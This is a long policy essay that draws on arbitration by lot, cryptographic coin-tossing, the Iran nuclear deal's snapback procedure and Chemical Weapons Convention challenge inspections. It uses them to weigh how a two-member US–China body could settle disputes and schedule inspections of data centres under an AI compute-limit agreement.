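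The *Eliza*, which came before the court in Rio in 1830, raised the question of whether one draw should settle a whole case. The judges first disagreed about whether to admit evidence that the ship's papers were false. They drew lots, and the British arbitrator let the evidence in. The Brazilians then argued that the final verdict was a separate disagreement and needed a new draw. They won the second draw, and their arbitrator decided for the ship. The British government's legal adviser concluded, too late, that one arbitrator should settle every dispute in the same case. Under the Brazilian reading, a side that lost a draw could hope to undo the result by finding another point to disagree about.

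#### Empty seats

Disease killed many of the European officials in Sierra Leone, and Brazil found it hard to recruit replacements. The court carried on with whoever was there, which was the opposite of the Jay Treaty's rule and favoured the country that kept its seats filled. For part of 1843 Brazil had a judge in Sierra Leone but no arbitrator, so drawing lots could only select the British arbitrator.

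Even so, the British members worried that Brazil would fill the seat. They asked London to end the Brazilian judge's right to call for a draw in cases about equipment. Lord Aberdeen, the Foreign Secretary, told them to "resist the call for an arbitrator", and British commissioners in both Sierra Leone and Rio took this as permission to refuse a draw. He later had to explain that they could argue against a draw but could not prevent one.

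When the arrangement with Brazil ended in 1845, Parliament passed a law under which British courts could try Brazilian slave ships alone.

### The American version

The United States refused for decades to join these courts. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Mixed Slave-Trade Courts, 1862-1870*, it agreed to join during the Civil War because Abraham Lincoln's government wanted to keep Britain from siding with the Confederacy. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

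The *Treaty between United States and Great Britain* set up courts in New York, Sierra Leone and the Cape of Good Hope, each with two judges, two arbitrators and the same procedure for drawing lots. It apparently drew on the earlier disputes. It listed ten kinds of suspicious equipment, such as shackles or far more drinking water than the crew needed, and any one of them was enough to condemn a ship unless its owner could clearly prove a lawful purpose. This removed the question that had led to lots being drawn in the cases of the *Galianna* and the *Ermelinda*. If an American judge or arbitrator was missing, a consul could take the seat, and British officials could decide alone only if no consul was available either.

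The courts never heard a case, and the two governments abolished them in 1870. The treaty is therefore evidence that the United States was willing to let a lot decide the fate of American merchant ships, but it provides little evidence of how the rule would have worked between the two countries.

### Lots in modern agreements

Later treaties often use the lot to choose among people whom neither side controls. One example is the 1907 Hague Convention on the peaceful settlement of disputes, to which both the United States and China belong. If the two arbitrators cannot agree on an umpire, each proposes two candidates who are citizens of neither country in the dispute, and a lot decides among the four. The United Nations reprinted this rule in its record of a claims tribunal that Britain and the United States set up in 1910. The side that wins the draw gets a candidate it likes, but not one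 of its own officials.

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020, uses a lot at a different point, to decide which government chooses a panel's chair. Five panellists normally hear a dispute, and the two governments first try to agree on a chair. If they fail, the winner of the draw chooses one who is not its own citizen. Each government then picks two panellists who are citizens of the other country. If the government defending the case refuses to take part in the draw, the complaining government chooses the chair from an agreed list. This keeps a boycott from stopping the panel the way boycotts stopped the boards in 1799.

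### A coin toss between rivals

Two officials in the same room can draw a name from a hat, but governments need another method if they are thousands of miles apart or suspect each other of rigging the draw. The computer scientist Manuel Blum published one in 1981, using the example of a divorced couple in different cities who want to toss a coin over the telephone to decide who keeps the car. Neither will believe the other's report of how the coin landed.

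Suppose Washington and Beijing use this method:

1. Washington secretly chooses 0 or 1 and adds a long string of random digits. It sends Beijing a cryptographic hash of the whole, the kind of short fingerprint that an operator could use to protect its logs.
2. Beijing chooses 0 or 1 and announces it openly.
3. Washington reveals its choice and the random digits. Beijing recalculates the hash and checks that it matches.
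4. If the two choices are the same, Washington wins. If they differ, Beijing wins.

Beijing cannot work out Washington's choice from the hash, and Washington cannot change its choice afterwards, because the new choice would not match the hash. Without the random digits, Beijing could calculate the hashes of 0 and 1 and see which one it had received. The toss is fair if at least one side chooses at random, so a government that follows the rules does not need to trust the other.

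The weakness is in the third step. Once Beijing has announced its choice, Washington knows who has won before Beijing does. If Washington has lost, it can claim a technical fault and refuse to open the envelope. If the rule is then to toss again, Washington wins half the time on the first toss and half of the remaining times on the second, or 75 per cent in all. If it can do this without limit, it always wins.

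More elaborate methods reduce this advantage, but the computer scientist Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that none can remove it. His proof covers any exchange of messages between two parties in which each must be able to name a result even if the other quits. Before the first message, each party's result is an independent fair coin toss, so the two agree only half the time. By the end they must always agree. In an exchange of ten rounds, with one message from each side per round, the chance of agreement has to rise from 50 to 100 per cent in 20 steps, so at least one step raises it by 2.5 percentage points or more. Cleve showed that a party can exploit such a step by quitting when the result looks bad for it. More rounds make the bias smaller but never zero. A third participant could solve the problem, since two honest parties could finish the toss without the one that quit, but the two sides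 would then be relying on an outsider again.

The governments can instead make quitting pointless by agreeing that a side loses the toss if it fails to open its envelope within, say, 24 hours. A side that quits could then bias the result only against itself. The trade agreement has much the same rule for a government that refuses to draw lots. A government would sometimes lose a toss because of a genuine computer failure, so each should also leave a paper copy of its choice, in a physical sealed envelope, at its embassy in the other's capital.

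The commissioners who quit in 1799 did so years after the draws, because they objected to how the winning side was using its majority. A forfeit rule can stop a government from blocking a draw, but it cannot make that government obey the decisions that follow.

### What a draw is worth

Fair draws can produce lopsided records. Over ten of them, the chance that a particular side loses eight or more is

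(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5 per cent.

The three numbers in brackets are the ways of losing exactly eight, nine and ten draws. The chance that one side or the other loses at least eight of the ten is about 11 per cent. A government that lost eight would have no evidence of cheating, but its opponents at home would hardly accept chance as the explanation.

The two sides could avoid this by shuffling ten cards, five for each government, and turning one over for each dispute. Each government would then win five of the ten. But a government that had counted the cards would know when its turn was coming and could hold back its most important dispute until then. Tossing a coin for one decision and giving the next to the loser has the same flaw, because both sides would know in advance who would win every second decision.

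The size of a loss matters more than the record. Suppose that winning a dispute over a dangerous AI project is worth 100 to each government, losing it costs 1,000, and leaving it deadlocked is worth 0. A fair draw is then worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450

to each of them, so both should refuse it. Loading the coin does not help either. A government with these stakes would need to win more than ten times out of eleven, or about 91 per cent of the time, before the draw was better than deadlock, and the two cannot both have such odds.

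The same arithmetic supports a draw when losing does little harm and deadlock does a lot. If a body cannot meet without a chair, each side might value winning the chair at 10, losing it at −10 and having no chair at −50. The draw is then worth 0 on average, far better than −50.

Deadlock can also be dangerous in a serious dispute. If an unresolved accusation might end in sabotage or air strikes, a government could value deadlock at −600 and prefer drawing lots, even if it valued that at −450. These figures are invented, and real governments would not agree on them. Each would have to judge how bad a deadlock was, and a government content with the existing situation would not want to risk it by drawing lots.

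### Why a lot rewards extreme demands

Drawing lots between two governments' proposals gives neither side a reason to ask for less. Suppose one wants to keep the limit on training runs at 10^24 operations and the other wants 3 × 10^24. The average result of the draw is 2 × 10^24. If the second government asks for 9 × 10^24 instead, the average rises to 5 × 10^24, and its chance of winning is still one half. The first government can reply by demanding a limit near zero.

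An outside arbitrator who had to choose the more reasonable of two offers would discourage extreme ones, because they would be more likely to lose. Arbitrators settle some American baseball players' salaries this way. In a draw by lot, an extreme offer is as likely to win as a reasonable one. The Jay Treaty's draw had the same fault, though it chose between people rather than policies. The Americans had no incentive to nominate a neutral man in London, and they put forward their own negotiator's former secretary.

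The prospect of a draw can still push two sides to compromise if both fear losing it. In the example where deadlock is worth −600 and the draw −450, suppose a limit halfway between the proposals is worth −50 to each side. Both would prefer that to the draw and would probably settle. The boundary commissioners of 1796 may have reasoned this way. By accepting Benson, the British member gave the casting vote to an American, but one he respected, and avoided an even chance of getting someone worse.

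This works only if the draw follows automatically from a deadlock, because otherwise a government that prefers deadlock to a concession will wait. Each side must also expect the other to accept a loss, and neither commission with a drawn fifth member would have given them reason to. The side that fears the draw less also gets the better bargain. If one government valued a loss at only −200, it would value the draw at −50 and could hold out for a compromise much closer to its own position.

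If deadlock is worth 0, the compromise, worth −50, is also worse than doing nothing. Governments with those stakes would see this before signing and leave the drawing of lots out of the agreement.

### What to leave to chance in an AI agreement

Lots seem well suited to choosing which site inspectors visit, provided both governments have already agreed on the number of visits. With the site drawn at random, an operator cannot clean up for a visit it does not expect, and an inspecting government cannot send every team to the same company.

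Blum's method needs a small change to choose inspection sites. Suppose the United States has declared 40 large data centres and numbered them from 0 to 39. China seals a number in that range, then the United States announces one. The inspectors add the two numbers, divide by 40 and go to the site whose number is the remainder. If China sealed 31 and the United States announced 17, the sum is 48 and the site is number 8. China should seal its number because the side that does so learns the result first. Its inspectors could travel towards the site before anyone in the United States knew where they were going, and open the envelope 24 hours before they wanted to enter. If China disliked the result and refused to open the envelope, it would lose that visit. For Chinese sites, the United States would seal the number.

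If inspectors drew five of the 40 sites every three months, a single site breaking the rules would have a 12.5 per cent chance of a visit each time and about a 41 per cent chance over a year. That might deter a government with a great deal to lose from exposure, but the draw would not cover sites the government had not declared.

The two governments could also draw lots to decide who chairs the joint body in its first year, and alternate afterwards, as long as the chair has no casting vote. If the chair could break ties, the draw would in effect settle every disputed decision that year, much as it did when Britain and the United States drew lots for a fifth commissioner under the Jay Treaty. Lots could decide whose test runs first on a model when both governments have tests to run and neither will wait, and which government strikes the first name from a list of possible umpires. In these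 cases losing the draw does little harm, and arguing over the choice would waste time.

The governments should not draw lots to decide whether a data centre broke the limit, because the result would be wrong half the time and even poor instruments would do better. They also should not use lots to decide whether fine-tuning counts as training. If they drew again for each case, two companies could do the same thing and get opposite rulings, as the owners of the *Galianna* and the *Ermelinda* did. A single draw could settle the definition for good, but so much would depend on it that the loser might walk out, as both sides did in 1799.

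## Letting one side's request stand: the Iran nuclear deal and the Chemical Weapons Convention

With a reversed default, a request or measure takes effect unless enough members agree to stop it. A tie therefore favours whoever made the request, and both governments know this in advance, unlike with a lottery. The United States and China have both joined agreements that work this way. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, one government's complaint could bring back United Nations sanctions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, one government's request can send inspectors into another member's territory for a "challenge inspection". Britain, France and Germany brought the sanctions back in 2025, but no government has ever requested a challenge inspection.

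### How the sanctions could return

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The full text is an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which the Council adopted unanimously, so China voted for the procedure. An accusation that Iran had broken the deal went through these steps:

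1. A Joint Commission of all eight participants had 15 days to resolve it.
2. Any participant could then take it to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days. At the same time, or instead, the accuser or the accused could ask for an Advisory Board of three people, one named by each side and one independent. The board had 15 days to give an opinion, which bound nobody.
3. The commission had up to five days to consider the opinion.
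4. If the accuser was still not satisfied and thought the breach significant, it could stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.
5. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day.

The whole process took at most 65 days unless the participants agreed by consensus to extend one of the early deadlines, so Iran could not delay it alone. No one else had to agree that Iran had broken the deal, since the fourth step depended only on the accuser's own opinion.

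Under the fifth step, the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so the United States, Britain or France could bring them back with a veto. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, as they could have in an ordinary vote on new sanctions. Keeping the question off the agenda would not have helped Iran either, because the sanctions also returned if the Council did nothing.

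China and Russia accepted this in public. Vitaly Churkin, the Russian ambassador, spoke of "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). But the Council decided, in paragraph 27 of the resolution, that the deal should not set a precedent for any other state. Beijing could cite that paragraph if Washington proposed a similar rule for AI, although it does not stop two governments from choosing the same rule.

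### Twenty-four days to open a door

The deal had a separate, faster procedure for suspected sites. The IAEA first asked Iran to address the agency's suspicions, a stage with no deadline. If the answers did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the two sides had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, the Joint Commission had 7 days to advise what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 more days to do it, for a maximum of 24 days from the access request.

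Most of the commission's decisions needed consensus. Under *Annex IV*, the commission's rules as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), access disputes needed only five votes out of eight. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had five, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal in May 2018, the four remaining Western members could no longer reach five votes without Russia or China.

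Owen Alterman, writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, saw other weak points. The agency might prefer not to ask for a visit, Iran might drag out the process, and three other participants could block a visit by voting with Iran. Critics in Washington objected mainly to the 24 days, which they thought gave Iran time to clean up. Defenders answered that uranium leaves traces that are hard to remove. In 2003, inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at a Tehran workshop that Iran had refurbished before letting them take samples.

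Computing leaves no such residue. In the data-centre dispute, the chips perform about 6.9 × 10^22 operations a day. If all of them were training one model, the run would pass the limit of 10^24 operations on the fifteenth day and end on the thirtieth. An accuser that requested access on the tenth day would get in on the thirty-fourth, four days after the run ended.

### The American attempt of 2020

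The three European governments started the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, after Iran had exceeded several of the deal's limits. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the participants extended the first deadline on 23 January and extended it indefinitely on 4 February. The Europeans had a reason to hold back. Iran had declared in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so completing the procedure would probably have destroyed the agreement.

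The United States sought that outcome on 20 August 2020, when it notified the Security Council of significant non-performance by Iran. President Trump had signed a memorandum headed "Ceasing U.S. Participation" in the deal more than two years earlier. American lawyers argued that the 2015 resolution still named the United States as a participant and had no provision removing a country that stopped taking part. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected the argument. Indonesia's ambassador, who was presiding, declined to put a resolution to the vote.

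In September Washington announced that the thirty days had passed and the sanctions were back. Almost no other government acted on this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The sanctions were supposed to return automatically after a valid complaint, but nobody had the job of deciding whether a complaint was valid. The same dispute could arise in a two-member body if one government suspended its participation and later wanted an inspection. One sentence in the agreement could prevent this by providing that a government that stops admitting inspectors loses its right to send them.

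### The European attempt of 2025

On 28 August 2025, with the power to bring sanctions back due to expire on 18 October, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council themselves. They offered to delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides did not reach a deal.

On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese draft that would have postponed the sanctions' return until 18 April 2026 (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September. Under the ordinary rule, Russia and China would have vetoed them.

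Both governments called the result invalid. They argued that the Europeans had broken the deal first by keeping some of their own sanctions, and had never finished the dispute steps they left open in 2020. According to Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, later said that the 2015 resolution had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme had ended with it. The Europeans reply that the resolution did not expire, because its terms cancelled the expiry if the old sanctions had already returned. Each position follows from its starting point, so the Council's members now disagree about which law is in force.

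### Sanctions without a committee

More than a year later, the sanctions have effect mainly among governments that accept them as valid. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to renew the panel of experts meant to monitor them, which by then had no members. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries had rejected eight candidates in April, and that the Council's sanctions committee for Iran could not work because members had not agreed on a chair. The British ambassador insisted that the sanctions still bound every member state.

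Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council on 27 October that the agency could not confirm what had happened to 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Russia and China had voted against adopting the agenda for that meeting, and lost only because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes. In November they joined Iran in stating that full inspections could resume only once hostilities had ended and Iran had guarantees against further attacks (Vesti Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*).

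The reversed default worked as its drafters intended for the one decision it covered. Carrying out that decision still required agreement, because the chair was chosen by consensus, members could reject experts, and the yearly mandate could be vetoed. An AI agreement that reversed the default for inspections but left inspectors' appointments or budgets to a joint vote would fail for the same reason. Inspectors, instruments and money would have to be in place from the day of signing and remain until both governments agreed to withdraw them.

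### The inspection nobody has requested

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The convention's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Doing so requires a three-quarters majority of all Council members, or 31 votes, and the Council may act only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

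The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, and they may stay for 84 hours unless both sides agree to more. The host must also record vehicles leaving the site while the inspectors wait. In the data-centre dispute, inspectors requested on the tenth day would enter on about the fifteenth or sixteenth, while the suspected run was still going.

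The rules on managed access protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. A host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals are present. It may restrict inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. The host may also log off its computers, which is harmless at a chemical plant but would hide almost all the evidence at a data centre. An AI version of these rules would have to protect the computers' contents while leaving the computers running, for example by letting inspectors take away only the total computing done for each use.

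The United States has formally accused both Russia and Iran of breaking the convention without requesting an inspection of either. In October 2021, 45 countries sent Russia written questions about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny instead of requesting an inspection, and Russia replied with questions of its own. The reasons for this caution are fairly clear. A request may expose the source of a suspicion. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to be cleared, as China did over the *Yinhe*. It can also retaliate with a request of its own. Some governments may have easier ways to apply pressure. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, but the absence of inspections could also mean that governments are afraid to request them.

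China prefers the opposite default. While negotiating the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, it wanted inspections to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council, but it settled for 30 votes in talks with the United States. Both governments signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it, and it is not in force. China has therefore signed treaties with both defaults, and the later one, which it bargained for, gives the accused country more protection.

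### Two seats

The Iran deal's threshold of five votes out of eight and the Chemical Weapons Convention's threshold of 31 out of 41 would make no sense in a body with two members. The convention also bars the accuser and the accused from voting, which would leave nobody to vote.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus for an inspection, so a tie stops it. The table compares that rule with the reverse, under which a tie would let the inspection of the data centre go ahead.

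| Accusing government | Operating government | "Inspect only if both agree" | "Inspect unless both agree not to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a visit | Opposes it | No inspection | Inspection |
| Wants a visit | Accepts it | Inspection | Inspection |
| Has dropped the charge | Wants a visit to clear its name | No inspection | Inspection |
| Has dropped the charge | Opposes a visit | No inspection | No inspection |

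The two rules differ only when the governments disagree. In that case, the consensus rule lets the accused government refuse inspectors, while the reversed default lets the accuser send them. In a body of two, a reversed default therefore gives each government a right to inspect the other, and the joint body only schedules the inspections. This settles every tie over inspections, but it removes the protection against malicious requests that 39 other governments were meant to provide under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

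The Iran deal's deadlines and advisory opinion would both work in a body with two seats. Deadlines need no majority, provided that only the two governments together can extend them. While the inspectors were travelling, a three-member board could give its opinion on whether the suspicion was reasonable, without delaying them. An accuser that had lost confidence in its evidence could cite the opinion as a reason to withdraw the accusation. The opinion would bind neither government, which would satisfy their objection to outside judges. The governments would need to appoint the board's independent member in advance, as they would an umpire.

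### Repeated requests

A request is easy for the accuser to make but can do the accused a great deal of harm. If inspectors had to stop a site's work for the full 84 hours, an accuser that requested an inspection every week would keep the site idle for half the year. Even inspections that didn't interrupt work would give the accuser's engineers a regular look at its rival's best data centres.

After an inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention's council may consider whether a government that misused its right to request one should pay for it. A US–China body with equal seats could not make that finding, because the government that requested the inspection would vote against it. A yearly cap on inspections would limit abuse without requiring a finding. With a cap of six, a government that used all its inspections on one site could idle it for 504 hours, just under 6 per cent of the year.

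Annual caps on inspections have worked between rivals. The New START treaty of 2010 let the United States and Russia each carry out 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases, and they completed more than 300 in total before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Neither government had to accuse the other to use its quota, so an inspection that found nothing embarrassed nobody. This avoids much of what seems to deter requests under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A similar quota would suit two governments that had to meet again the next week.

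If visits are capped, a country that wants to cheat can wait until the other side has used its last one. To keep such gaps short, the agreement could release one visit every two months and let each government save up to three. It could also restore any visit at which instruments detected a training run above the limit, so that only mistaken suspicions used up the quota. Equal quotas would still give unequal coverage if the countries had different numbers of sites. If one country had 40 large data centres and the other 20, six visits would reach at most 15 per cent of the sites in the first and 30 per cent in the second, and the country with fewer sites could reasonably ask for more visits.

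### If the accused keeps the door shut

A voting rule cannot force a country to admit inspectors. The United States has already planned for refusal, with a law that lets the president turn away chemical weapons inspectors on national security grounds, and China should be expected to plan for it at least as much.

A reversed default changes what a refusal means. Under the consensus rule, a government that refuses is casting a lawful vote, and honest governments with secrets to protect will do so often. Suppose the accuser thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the data centre broke the limit, that a guilty government would always refuse, and that an innocent one would refuse 80 per cent of the time. After a refusal, the chance of guilt is

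0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 12 per cent,

so the accuser has learned almost nothing. If refusal is a breach, and managed access makes a visit cheap enough that an innocent government refuses only 5 per cent of the time, the chance becomes

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69 per cent.

The percentages are invented, but the comparison shows that the two rules depend on each other. Without good protection for secrets, innocent governments would keep refusing, so a refusal would still prove little.

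The accuser then needs a penalty it can impose alone. The Security Council could punish Iran until friendly governments blocked enforcement, and NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* calls Iran's latest referral to the Council largely symbolic. China and the United States each have a veto, so the Council could not punish either of them. The Iran deal also let a complaining government stop performing its own commitments. That is a poor penalty for AI, because an accuser that suspended the compute limit would be responding to one dangerous training run by carrying out another.

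Trade would be safer to suspend. The two countries' 2020 trade deal already lets the complaining side withdraw an obligation on its own judgment, and the tariff cuts their new Board of Trade is to work out could be used the same way. The size of the penalty matters, since the Europeans waited more than five years to use one that was likely to end the whole Iran deal. A suspension that began the day a side refused an inspection and ended the day the inspectors entered would be easier to use and reverse.

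A clear refusal also creates a danger that a deadlock does not. The IAEA's board formally declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. The vote probably did not cause the attack, which Israel had been preparing for much longer, but Tehran has since accused Grossi of supplying arguments for war. An accuser could easily present a refused inspection as the "credible evidence" that permits force under the draft by Scher and colleagues. An agreement with a reversed default would therefore need to list the measures a refusal permits and rule out force while they are being tried.
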